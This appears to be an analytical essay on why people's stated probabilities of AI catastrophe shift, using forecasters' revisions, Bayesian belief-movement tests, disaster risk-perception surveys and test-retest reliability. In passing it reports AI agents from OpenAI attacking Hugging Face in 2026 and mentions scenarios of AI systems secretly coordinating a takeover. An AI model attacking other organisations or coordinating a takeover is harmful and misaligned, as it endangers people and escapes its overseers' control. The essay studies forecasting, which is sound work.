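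It's hard to say how large the change was, because "above 10%" could mean 11% or 30%. The starting estimate of 5% is also slightly uncertain, because Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps. A rise to 10% is a change of 0.75 in log-odds from 5%, but only 0.39 from 7%.

In a footnote, Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. That range is 2.4 wide in log-odds, more than three times the distance from 5% to 10%. Anyone who heard him say "5%" one month and "10%" the next should therefore have assumed that his view hadn't changed much. Presumably he added the note because he thought the whole range had moved, but a reader can't check this from two numbers.

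A 2023 essay by Carlsmith suggests one possible reason his estimate rose. For years the arguments had convinced him intellectually, but the danger didn't feel real, and he took that as a reason for doubt. By the time of the essay he gave his gut feeling less weight, partly because the latest language models had surprised him at a gut level even though he had expected such progress. If this shift had already begun in 2022, his estimate may have risen because he stopped discounting arguments he already accepted, not because he heard new ones.

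### Liam Robins: from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published the calculations behind both of his estimates, so we can see which parts changed. In June 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira lists eleven claims people make against AI doom, such as that powerful AI isn't coming soon or that intelligence makes a system moral. Robins estimated how likely each claim was to be true, except the last, which is about whether such forecasts make sense. He combined the numbers and got a 37.5% chance of doom.

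Robins thought his first result was far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried either. Together the three factors come to 0.09, which brought his estimate down to 3.38% and would have reduced even a first result of 100% to 9%. A commenter on the article suspected that Robins might have picked other factors if his first result had been different. Robins conceded that he had believed something between 1% and 5% before he started, and that landing in the middle of that range was a warning sign of confirmation bias.

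The factors also reduced the effect of new evidence on Robins's published estimate. In the article's first version, eleven days earlier, he had put the chance that AI would be aligned with human interests by default at 40%. He then read a paper by Anthropic on misbehaving AI systems and cut this to 15%. His first result rose by about seven percentage points, but his published estimate rose only from 2.76% to 3.38%.

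Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, went through the list again fourteen months later and kept six of his nine numbers. He cut the chance that powerful AI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, and the chance that intelligence makes AI moral from 30% to 15%. He raised the chance that humans will stop a dangerous system in time from 20% to 30%, because recent incidents had alarmed people without being catastrophic. These changes brought his first result to 42.2%.

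He changed his adjustments to that result much more. He dropped the factor for failed prophecies because he now thinks the fair comparison is with leading experts who warn about their own field, and because nobody would be around to notice if an earlier prophecy of extinction had come true. He also dropped the factor for developers and officials, calling his earlier trust in them naive. By then, many insiders were publicly warning of the danger. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help control the pace of development.

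He kept the superforecasters, but as part of an average. Their median chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, and he gave it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The table shows what several methods give with his 2025 and 2026 beliefs. Only the 3.4% and the 17.4% are his own.

| Method | Beliefs of 2025 (37.5%) | Beliefs of 2026 (42.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability by 0.09 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
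| Multiply the odds by 0.09 | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Average with superforecasters, in percentages | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Average with superforecasters, in log-odds | 4.6% | 4.9% |

If he had kept his old method, a year of events would have raised his estimate from 3.4% to 3.8%. The new method would have raised it to 15.5% even if he had learned nothing about the eleven claims. On the log-odds scale, those claims account for only about 7% or 8% of the total change. (The new method was partly a response to events too, since one reason for dropping the developers and officials was that they had begun to sound the alarm.)

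The second and fourth rows make the rise look even less secure. Robins called his three factors Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. Multiplying the odds would have made his 2025 estimate 5.1%. In 2026 he admitted that his 60% weight was largely arbitrary and that he could just as easily have adjusted logarithmically, which would have given him 4.9%. With those two choices, his estimate would have fallen slightly over the year, with the same beliefs about AI.

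Robins also gave an intermediate figure in mid-2025, soon after the first article, in a conversation Shapira recorded, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He began at about 3%. Shapira read him warnings from former US security officials, and after nearly an hour Robins weakened all three factors and arrived at 8%, though he said his gut feeling was still about 5%.

The 2026 article measures the change from 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%. Someone who read only the two articles would think his estimate had risen over a year, but about half of the rise, in log-odds, happened in one conversation. Still, his estimate didn't fall back to 3% afterwards, as it should have if the conversation had only temporarily moved it from a fixed baseline.

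### Other people's figures

Differences in what people mean by doom matter most when interpreting Geoffrey Hinton's estimates. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, notes that he once said 10% and later said "kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity. The change may not reflect a large increase in his estimate of catastrophe, because an outcome can fail to be good without being a catastrophe.

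In a recorded session with METR in June 2024, Hinton gave two figures. His own impression was above 50%, but after allowing for other people's opinions he said 10–20%. The gap between them is at least 1.4 in log-odds and could be more than 2.2, so it may well be larger than the change Robins reported after a year. Quoting one figure after the other would wrongly suggest that Hinton had changed his mind, as it would with Paul Christiano's 20% and 50%.

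David Shapiro, who writes a newsletter on AI, also revised his estimate after changing his method, but his fell. In *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*, he says he used to be around 30% and now uses Bayesian networks and the "wisdom of the crowd". The table compares his revision with those of six other people. A plus sign means a rise.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change in log-odds | Event, deadline and match | Stated reason |
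|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5%, April 2021 | Over 10%, May 2022 | +0.75 or more | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070; same question | None in the note |
| Robins | 3.38%, June 2025 | 17.42%, August 2026 | +1.80 | Doom by 2040, later apparently by 2050; not quite the same | Mostly a new method |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | About 20%, 2021 | Over 80%, December 2023 (both reported second-hand) | +2.77 or more | "Doom", with no definition or deadline; match unclear | None reported |
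| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, undated | 10–20% overall and over 50% on his own impression, June 2024 | 0 to +0.8, or over +2.2 | No deadline; the two later answers are to different questions | Allowance for others' opinions |
| Scott Alexander | 33%, before the tournament results | 20–25%, 2023 | −0.4 to −0.7 | Extinction from AI; same event | Results of the 2022 tournament |
| Shapiro | About 30%, undated | 12.70%, a later August | −1.08 | "Doom"; match unclear | New method |
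| Shapira | 50%, probably before mid-2024 | 50%, 2026 | 0 | AI kills everyone within our lifetimes; probably the same | No change |

Percentage points are a misleading measure of how large a revision was. Shapiro's estimate fell by 17 points and Robins's rose by 14, but Robins's odds changed about sixfold and Shapiro's about threefold. Log-odds comparisons can also mislead when people do them in their heads. Shapira told Robins that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to more than 90%, but the equivalent is going from 50% to about 74%.

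Carlsmith, Hinton and Robins each had an argument for a higher figure but discounted it. Carlsmith did so because of his own gut feeling, Hinton because of other people's opinions, and Robins because of the superforecasters' forecasts. Much of the change in their figures seems to depend on the size of that discount. We can measure this for Robins, whose argument itself barely changed. A person's view of the danger could therefore be quite stable while the figure they announce changes several-fold.

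### Why these people are not a fair sample

Six of the seven people in the table have given different figures, but this shouldn't be taken as a sign that most people do. Changed estimates get publicity, while people rarely write articles to say that theirs are the same. Robins put both of his numbers in the titles of his articles. Shapira's podcast advertised the change in the title of the episode, and did so again in February 2026 for the streamer Destiny, who had also raised his estimate.

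This can make noise look like a change of mind. Suppose people's beliefs never change, but their answers are typically off by 0.75 in log-odds, the error assumed in an earlier example. If everyone answers twice, about half will seem to have at least doubled or halved their odds. If only that half publish their new figures, the average published change will be nearly fourfold, which is larger than Shapiro's or Alexander's. Noise should produce as many falls as rises. The table has somewhat more rises, but seven people are far too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

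Publishing a figure can also keep it from changing. Shapira has said 50% in interviews before and after he built a podcast around the question, and by now his listeners expect that number. He may believe it every time, but 50% is so round that he could have moved from 45% to 55% without anyone noticing. Carlsmith warned in 2023 that it is better to just say "oops" than to stick to old views for the sake of consistency.

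Robins's six unchanged numbers have a similar problem. He went through the first article to write the second, so he could see each old answer before giving the new one. For several of the six, he wrote only that nothing had changed his mind. If he had answered without looking at the first article, he might have said 30% or 15% where he repeated 20%.

People's audiences and jobs also change between statements. Hinton left Google in May 2023. Christiano gave his estimates before he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, where any new figure would have sounded official. Robins gave his 8% to a host, Shapira, who praised him for updating and told him that he now almost counted as "sane", a label Shapira normally keeps for estimates between 10% and 90%. Some of this probably affected what people said, although Robins went much further in the same direction a year later, when he was writing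 alone.

The timing of questions adds an upward bias. Frightening events prompt journalists to ask about extinction and people to write about it. The press reported Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in September 2026, just after another Anthropic researcher had quit. Robins published in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who normally thinks 5% but says 10% for a week after every scare could look like a steady 10% in the press if nobody asks at other times.

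People occasionally respond to AI news by saying that their estimate hasn't changed. In September 2026, after OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai, wrote that his estimate hadn't changed much. He put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at under 1%. He could have given the same answer if his estimate had risen ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%.

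## Whether estimates follow evidence, news or mood

A person's estimate of catastrophe can rise after a piece of news because the news was informative or only because it was alarming, and an observer may not be able to tell which. But the person's other beliefs limit how much new information should change the estimate, so it helps to first work out how large a change the evidence could justify.

### How far evidence alone could move an estimate

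Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered separately for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The first two columns of figures show the median expert's answers, and the last two combine them.

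| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Total, with a 20% chance of rapid progress | Total, with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.26% | 0.54% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6% |

The totals are only an illustration, because they treat the two scenarios as the only possibilities. For 2100, if r is the chance of rapid progress, the total is

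r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

A year of surprising new models might raise a person's probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%. That is a large change of mind, but it raises their total estimate of catastrophe only from 3.6% to 6%. This is a rise of 0.54 in log-odds, smaller than a move from 5% to 10%, which an unsure person might make within a few days without learning anything. A reasonable response to a remarkable year could easily be hard to distinguish from noise in a single person's answers.

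By the same figures, different expectations about the speed of AI progress can explain only some of the disagreement between people. If two experts share these conditional estimates, but one is certain of rapid progress and the other is certain of slow progress, their overall estimates will be 10% and 2%, which differ by a factor of five. Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand, so news about the speed of progress could not bring them close together unless it also changed what the two men expect powerful AI to do.

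A more realistic total should also include the panel's middle scenario, moderate progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in the first wave gave, on average, a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This range is still rough because it combines averages with medians, and the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

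It's also disputed whether the 23% is a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. Only the second expects to learn much by 2030.

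People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the survey of May and June 2026, the panel also forecast when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model. Panellists who expected an early restriction took this as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. Both readings are sensible, so we can't judge whether someone follows the evidence from the direction of their change alone.

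### A test for too much movement

Two economists found a way to judge changes of belief without deciding what the news meant. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps learning should, on average, become more certain. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. For a coherent believer,

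expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to 0%, a squared movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average squared movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

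The rule holds because a coherent person can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. For one step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′), and the expected value of p − p′ is zero. This is true whatever the evidence is and however often it arrives.

Suppose someone's catastrophe estimates over a year are 20, 40, 20, 40 and 20%. Each of the four changes is 0.04 when squared, so the total movement is 0.16. Their uncertainty at 20% is 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.16. In one year, their estimate has moved as much as would be expected from that starting point until the question is settled, but they are no closer to certainty than when they began.

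This proves little about that person, even though it looks bad. A coherent person whose estimate is 20% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 40%, and from there up to a 75% chance of returning to 20% before the matter is settled. A coherent person could therefore follow the whole path up to 14% of the time. To fail the test on a single path, someone who starts at 50% would need total movement of more than about 2, which is over eight times the expected amount. A single path can never fail for moving too little, so the test can't show that someone who has repeated 5% since 2015 is ignoring all new evidence.

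With many paths, luck averages out. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters who predicted 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues also studied. The forecasters' estimates moved about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters changed their estimates too much.

This excess was partly a personal habit. The correlation between a forecaster's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23, and it rose to 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. If a person's beliefs were coherent, excess movement in one half would not predict excess movement in the next, so some people apparently change their estimates too much repeatedly. How they react to news may be more stable than any particular estimate they give.

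A person's estimate can move too much for several reasons, including overreacting to new information and giving too little weight to what they already knew, as if they had partly forgotten it. In one simulation, people who gave each new signal 25% too much weight moved their estimates 1.27 times as much as their gains in certainty justified. For people who gave their previous beliefs only three-quarters of the proper weight, the figure was 2.4 times. Forgetting last year's arguments about AI could therefore unsettle someone's estimate more than overreacting to this week's headline.

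*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI headlines are weak evidence about extinction. If the finding applies to estimates of AI risk, a person's estimate might shift from week to week with the headlines and still move too little when strong evidence arrives.

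Random error in the answers also adds to movement. To explain all the excess movement in the tournament, a forecaster who believed 50% would typically have to give an answer about 13 percentage points off, which Augenblick and Rabin think implausible. For catastrophe estimates, though, large errors are plausible. Only six swings between 1% and 10%, the range Carlsmith gave for his own estimate, would add up to all the movement expected from a person who starts at 5%.

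Nobody could run this test convincingly on catastrophe estimates today. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it on data with a total movement below 3, and a coherent person who starts at 5% contributes only about 0.05 by the time the question is resolved. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the first and last forecasts of all 22 participants give a total movement of only about 0.107 and a total fall in uncertainty of about 0.111. These totals are almost equal, as they should be for coherent believers, but most of the movement came from one person who went from 60% to 30%. The calculation also leaves out any forecasts made in between.

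More participants would only partly help. The tournament covered 291 separate events, but everyone who estimates the chance of AI catastrophe is forecasting the same event. If a thousand people raise their estimates after the same frightening AI release, that is closer to one piece of evidence about human reasoning than to a thousand. A better study would ask each person many questions about AI, including some that will soon have answers, and check whether the people who revise their estimates too much on those questions also change their catastrophe estimates the most.

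### Rises a person could have seen coming

Steadily growing worry can also be a mistake. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a familiar pattern in which a company releases a new model, people find it better than the last one, and many who hadn't worried about AI begin to. That makes sense if they didn't expect such a good model, but if they did, their earlier estimates should already have included the worry.

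His example uses a future model, GPT-6, that a person thinks 80% likely to be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of doom at 50%; if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Suppose a person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 42%, and sees an 80% chance that their estimate will rise to 50% and a 20% chance that it will fall to 10%. They will probably become more worried, which is coherent because the less likely fall is large enough to balance the likely rise. A coherent person can therefore often predict the direction of their next change, but they cannot expect their estimate to rise on average.

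The mistake happens when the person can't imagine the future model well. They guess in the abstract that they would say 20% if it were scary smart, which gives an estimate of 18% today. Then the model arrives, it frightens them, and they say 50%. Their estimate has nearly tripled after an event they had thought 80% likely.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own report. He had given a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, so his 5% for catastrophe implied a risk of less than 8% once such systems existed. Soon after publishing, he imagined facing machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and he expected to be much more frightened than that figure implied. He raised his estimate to above 10% because of this expected reaction, without needing any outside event, though his 2022 note did not give this reason.

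Carlsmith himself raises the objection that fear at close range isn't evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash far more likely once they're on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. He still trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen much more of it. Airlines' safety records show that the nervous passenger is wrong. No such record exists for superhuman AI, so it's a matter of judgement whether a frightened future self would be better informed or just more frightened.

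His essay also gives a clear example of a feeling changing without new information. In April 2023, researchers published an experiment in which 25 AI agents lived together in a simulated town, similar to the computer game The Sims. When Carlsmith read about it, he felt he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have thought such an experiment very likely and a friend had told him to expect something like it. He had the same reaction when he first tried one of that period's new language models.

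Some people should expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%, even though the passenger still expects to survive. Someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it is probably safe is in a similar position. Each year of progress reduces the chance that powerful AI never arrives, so their estimate should rise gradually.

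But this gradual rise has a limit. In the boat example, the absence of a sign can raise the risk from 8% to 10%, but not to 50%. Similarly, if a person already thought AI progress very likely and catastrophe very unlikely, progress can explain little of a large rise in their estimate. The rest would need another explanation, such as new evidence that the systems are harder to control than they had assumed, or an earlier estimate that was too low.

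### Risk judgments around disasters

Nuclear accidents are a useful comparison for AI incidents because they also involve a dreaded technology whose dangers most people can't observe. But researchers don't know in advance when an accident will happen, so they can't time a survey to come just before it. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022), which examines surveys around the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, notes that long-running studies comparing attitudes before and after technological disasters are scarce.

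In a regular opinion survey of people living around Tokyo, the share who were anxious about a nuclear accident rose from 49.8% in January 2011, before the Fukushima accident, to 70.8% a year later. But anxiety is not the same as a probability estimate. *Changes in risk perceptions before and after nuclear accidents* compares surveys from January 2010 and December 2011 about another Japanese plant, Kashiwazaki–Kariwa. Residents thought less of the plant's overall benefits after Fukushima because they had changed how heavily they weighed its costs against its benefits, not because they expected more accidents.

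A similar split could appear with AI. After a bad incident, people might care more about the danger, want stricter rules and talk about it constantly, while their estimate of the probability of extinction stayed the same. A survey would then find a big change if it measured only worry, but almost none if it measured only probability estimates.

*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* describes a survey conducted three years after the Fukushima accident in an area of China that researchers had surveyed earlier. Perceptions of risk had mostly recovered, though to different degrees, and the people whose acceptance of nuclear power had fallen furthest had regained much of it. This resembles a temporary move away from a baseline. But people were still more opposed to a nuclear station in their own city than they had been before the accident, and much less tolerant of incidents.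 The shock therefore seems to have faded from some judgments but not others.

These comparisons describe groups, and only a panel that follows the same people could show whether the same individuals stayed the most worried. The psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist had a Swiss study of this kind under way when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that trust strongly affected how risky and how beneficial people found nuclear power, both directly before the accident and after it. That suggests some continuity in the basis of their judgments, although the study covered only the short term.

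Several larger panels began after the accident, so they can measure how fear fades but not how much it first rose. *Attitudes toward possible food radiation contamination following the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Kusumi, Miura and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,752 people in ten waves, from six months to nine years after the accident. *Worry about Radiation and Its Risk Factors* covers five to ten years afterwards. Of the 1,754 people whose worry it measured in the first wave, 701 were left in the fifth. Dropout like this makes changes in worry hard to measure. If calmer people lose interest and stop replying, the average worry of those who remain can stay high while individuals are calming down.

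Surveying the same people repeatedly can separate lasting differences between them from temporary changes in each person. Murakami, Takebayashi and colleagues did this with five yearly waves from people affected by the Fukushima disaster. They modeled each answer as the person's constant level of perceived radiation risk plus a deviation, then used the deviations to examine whether changes in perceived risk come before or after a move into or out of Fukushima Prefecture. The same kind of model could show whether a person's estimate of AI catastrophe rises after a month when they were unusually anxious, or whether anxious people just give higher estimates all the time.

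Distressed people tend to perceive more risk. According to *Changes in Risk Perception of the Health Effects of Radiation*, people with poor mental health after the Fukushima disaster were more likely to believe that radiation would harm their health. Psychological distress was also associated with higher perceived risk a year after the disaster, though evacuees' actual exposure was limited. Distress may have made the danger seem greater, but expecting to fall ill is also distressing, and the people who lost most in the disaster had reason both to be distressed and to expect harm.

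### Mood without information

An experiment can show whether mood affects risk estimates or the other way round by changing people's mood with something that tells them nothing about the risk. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style story about a person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The sad stories generally raised the estimates, by about as much for causes unrelated to the story as for related ones. Even a sad story in which nobody died had this effect, and a cheerful one lowered the estimates. Readers couldn't have learned anything about road accidents from a story about leukaemia, so the feeling itself must have caused most of the change.

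The particular emotion also matters. In experiments that Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner published in 2001, fearful people were pessimistic about risks, while angry people were optimistic, much like happy people. Lerner and her colleagues tested this on a national sample of Americans that autumn, after the September 2001 attacks. People whom the researchers had led to feel afraid about the attacks thought further harm from terrorism more likely than those led to feel angry. An AI incident that angers one reader and frightens another might therefore push their estimates in opposite directions, at least for a while.

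Researchers asked the same people to judge the risk twice, about a year apart. Participants' judgments had changed, but they tended not to notice, and they misremembered their original answers. This is a good reason not to rely on people's memory of their old p(doom) unless they wrote it down.

These experiments show that mood can shift a group's average estimate, but not that it explains why one person says 1% and another 50%. A passing mood should raise the same person's estimate on some days and lower it on others, which would mainly lower test-retest correlations. The experiments also don't show that mood sways people with firm views about AI as easily as someone guessing the number of deaths from leukaemia.

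Carlsmith says his own view varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems secretly coordinating a takeover sounds suspiciously specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts stand out at different times. This is very close to Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers. Mood may affect which part comes to mind.

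Carlsmith wonders whether such variation should count as a failure of reasoning. A reader who commented on his essay thinks it should, if the person can predict it. Someone at 20% should put the chance of ever reaching 30% at two-thirds at most, and someone at 30% should put the chance of returning to 20% at seven-eighths at most. The chance of making ten such round trips is then less than half a percent. A person who expects to alternate between the two all year would do better to settle on one figure in between and treat today's feeling as probably noise.

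### GPT-4 and the incidents of 2026

AI Impacts ran surveys in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median answer to the undated extinction question stayed at 5%, even though the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The surveys drew on different lists of conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that, where they checked, the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else. The change in conferences therefore probably isn't hiding a large rise in the estimate.

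The extinction question had no deadline, so someone who was always sure that human-level AI would arrive eventually could bring the date forward by 13 years and keep the same estimate. One might still have expected the extinction figure to rise if faster progress means more danger, as LEAP's experts believe.

The Harvard audience of March 2026 gave individual answers, but before and after a talk instead of a news event. Kestin and Soares found that people's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would change theirs. The changes don't seem to have come mainly from people who already leaned towards alarm, although with 89 people a moderate tendency of that kind would be easy to miss.

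The summer of 2026 offered a much harsher test. LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June. Two days later, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A poll of new respondents in August could show whether the public had become more worried, but not which people had changed or whether they later calmed down. The institute has dated answers that identified people gave just before these events, and could ask them the same questions again.

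Such a repeat could also help to separate evidence from mood, because the panel forecast catastrophes from every cause as well as from AI. For a world of rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% for any catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each person attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about two-thirds in that world, compared with roughly 30% in a world of slow progress. A break-in at a company by AI agents is evidence about AI but hardly any about asteroids or natural pandemics. If panellists had raised only the AI part of their estimates since June, they would seem to be responding to evidence. If they had raised the rest as well, they would seem more like the readers of Johnson and Tversky's sad stories. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved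 in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to imagine one without it.

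## What low stability would imply about temperament

If a survey found that people's catastrophe estimates changed a great deal from one year to the next, one might argue that temperament can't be their main source. The argument would be that a person's emotional tendencies last for decades, and a lasting cause should have lasting effects.

The premise about temperament is well supported, but the conclusion is much weaker because it depends on why the estimates changed, which a low test-retest correlation doesn't show.

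### How long anxiety lasts

Psychologists usually measure trait and state anxiety with a questionnaire by Charles Spielberger, which has twenty questions for each. Lance et al. (2019) cite a review in which the average test-retest correlation was 0.88 for the trait questions and 0.70 for the state questions.

Studies over many years more often measure neuroticism, the Big Five trait of being prone to anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions. In *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (Replication Index, 2019), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analyses data from American adults who were surveyed three times, about ten years apart. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students from their first year to their sixth. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations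 from 152 studies of personality traits in general.

| What people were asked about | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trait anxiety (review cited by Lance et al.) | Various | 0.88 |
| State anxiety (same review) | Various | 0.70 |
| Neuroticism, American adults (Replication Index) | 10 years | 0.78 and 0.80 |
| Neuroticism, same adults | 20 years | 0.72 |
| Neuroticism, medical students | Year 1 to 3, and Year 3 to 6 | 0.72 and 0.67 |
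| Neuroticism, medical students | Year 1 to 6 | 0.57 |
| Personality traits, college age (Roberts and DelVecchio) | 6.7 years | 0.54 |
| Personality traits, age 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 |
| Personality traits, ages 50 to 70 | 6.7 years | about 0.74 |

Schimmack's figures may be higher than the students' partly because they come from a statistical model that removes some of the error in individual questions. Age may also contribute. But *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer analysis covering 178,503 people, found little further increase in rank-order stability after age 25. Most people who give catastrophe estimates professionally are probably old enough to have a fairly settled temperament.

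Even answers about passing feelings are surprisingly stable. Lance et al. used three yearly interviews with 310 people caring for elderly relatives. After allowing for measurement error, they estimated that 84% of the variance in trait anxiety was stable over the whole period. For state anxiety, which is how anxious people felt at the moment they were asked, the figure was 66%.

Some of that stability may have come from the caregivers' circumstances. The lasting part of their trait anxiety correlated at 0.45 with the lasting part of how difficult their relative's behaviour was. Someone whose frightening situation doesn't change will have the same pattern of anxiety scores as someone with an anxious temperament. Lance et al. also mention a study of schoolchildren in which only 52% of the variance in anxiety was stable over four years.

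### How strongly a noisy estimate can correlate with anxiety

If people answer imprecisely, a real link between temperament and their estimates will look weaker than it is. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out the reasoning, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904.

Let A be a person's measured anxiety and P their stated estimate in log-odds. Each is the sum of a true value and an error:

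A = a + e, and P = p + u

If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true values, A and P vary together exactly as much as a and p do. But the errors make A and P more spread out, and a correlation is the shared variation divided by the two standard deviations. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't error, so r_A = V(a)/V(A) and r_P = V(p)/V(P). The correlation we observe is then

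r(A, P) = r(a, p) × √(r_A × r_P)

The true correlation r(a, p) can't be more than 1, so the observed correlation can't be more than the square root. A cautious reliability for anxiety is 0.80. Nobody has measured the reliability of the catastrophe estimate, so 0.50 is a guess. With these values, the square root is √0.40, or about 0.63. Even if anxiety completely determined people's catastrophe estimates, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.63. If it found 0.20, the true correlation would be 0.20/0.63, or about 0.32.

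That correction also increases the uncertainty. With 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from about 0.06 to 0.33. Dividing by the ceiling widens that range to about 0.10 to 0.52, so the link could be trivial or fairly strong.

A similar calculation shows how strongly temperament could correlate with people's answers when the test-retest correlation is low. If temperament is the only thing that carries over from one answer to the next, and it correlates with each answer at c, the two answers correlate at c². A test-retest correlation of 0.5 therefore allows temperament to correlate with each answer at up to 0.71. The 0.43 estimated earlier for researchers' views of AI's long-run impact would allow up to 0.66, and a test-retest correlation of 0.2 would allow up to 0.45.

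So the original argument works in a limited form. A constant temperament can't explain a larger share of the variance in single answers than the test-retest correlation, unless other influences tend to push the same person in opposite directions on the two occasions. If that correlation is 0.2, at least 80% of the variance comes from other sources, so temperament is not the main source of what someone says on a given day.

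Temperament could still be the main source of what a person *usually* says. If 20% of the variance in single answers comes from temperament and the rest varies independently from one answer to the next, averaging 16 answers from each person cuts the independent part to a sixteenth, from 0.80 to 0.05. Temperament would then account for 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, of the variance in people's averages.

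### What a third answer adds

All of this assumes that the part of the estimate that doesn't last is noise. It might instead be real change in belief, and two answers per person can't distinguish the two. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method that, like Kiley and Vaisey's test, uses a third answer to tell them apart. Real changes accumulate over time and errors don't, so only real change makes the first and third answers differ more than the first and second.

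If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, Heise's method gives

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Dividing r₁₂ by the reliability then shows how stable the beliefs themselves were between the first two surveys. In each row of the table, answers from consecutive surveys correlate at 0.5, so someone with only two surveys could not tell the rows apart.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability of the answers | Stability of the beliefs, per interval | Interpretation |
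|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Beliefs are constant and answers are noisy |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Some noise and some real change |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Answers are exact and beliefs really change |

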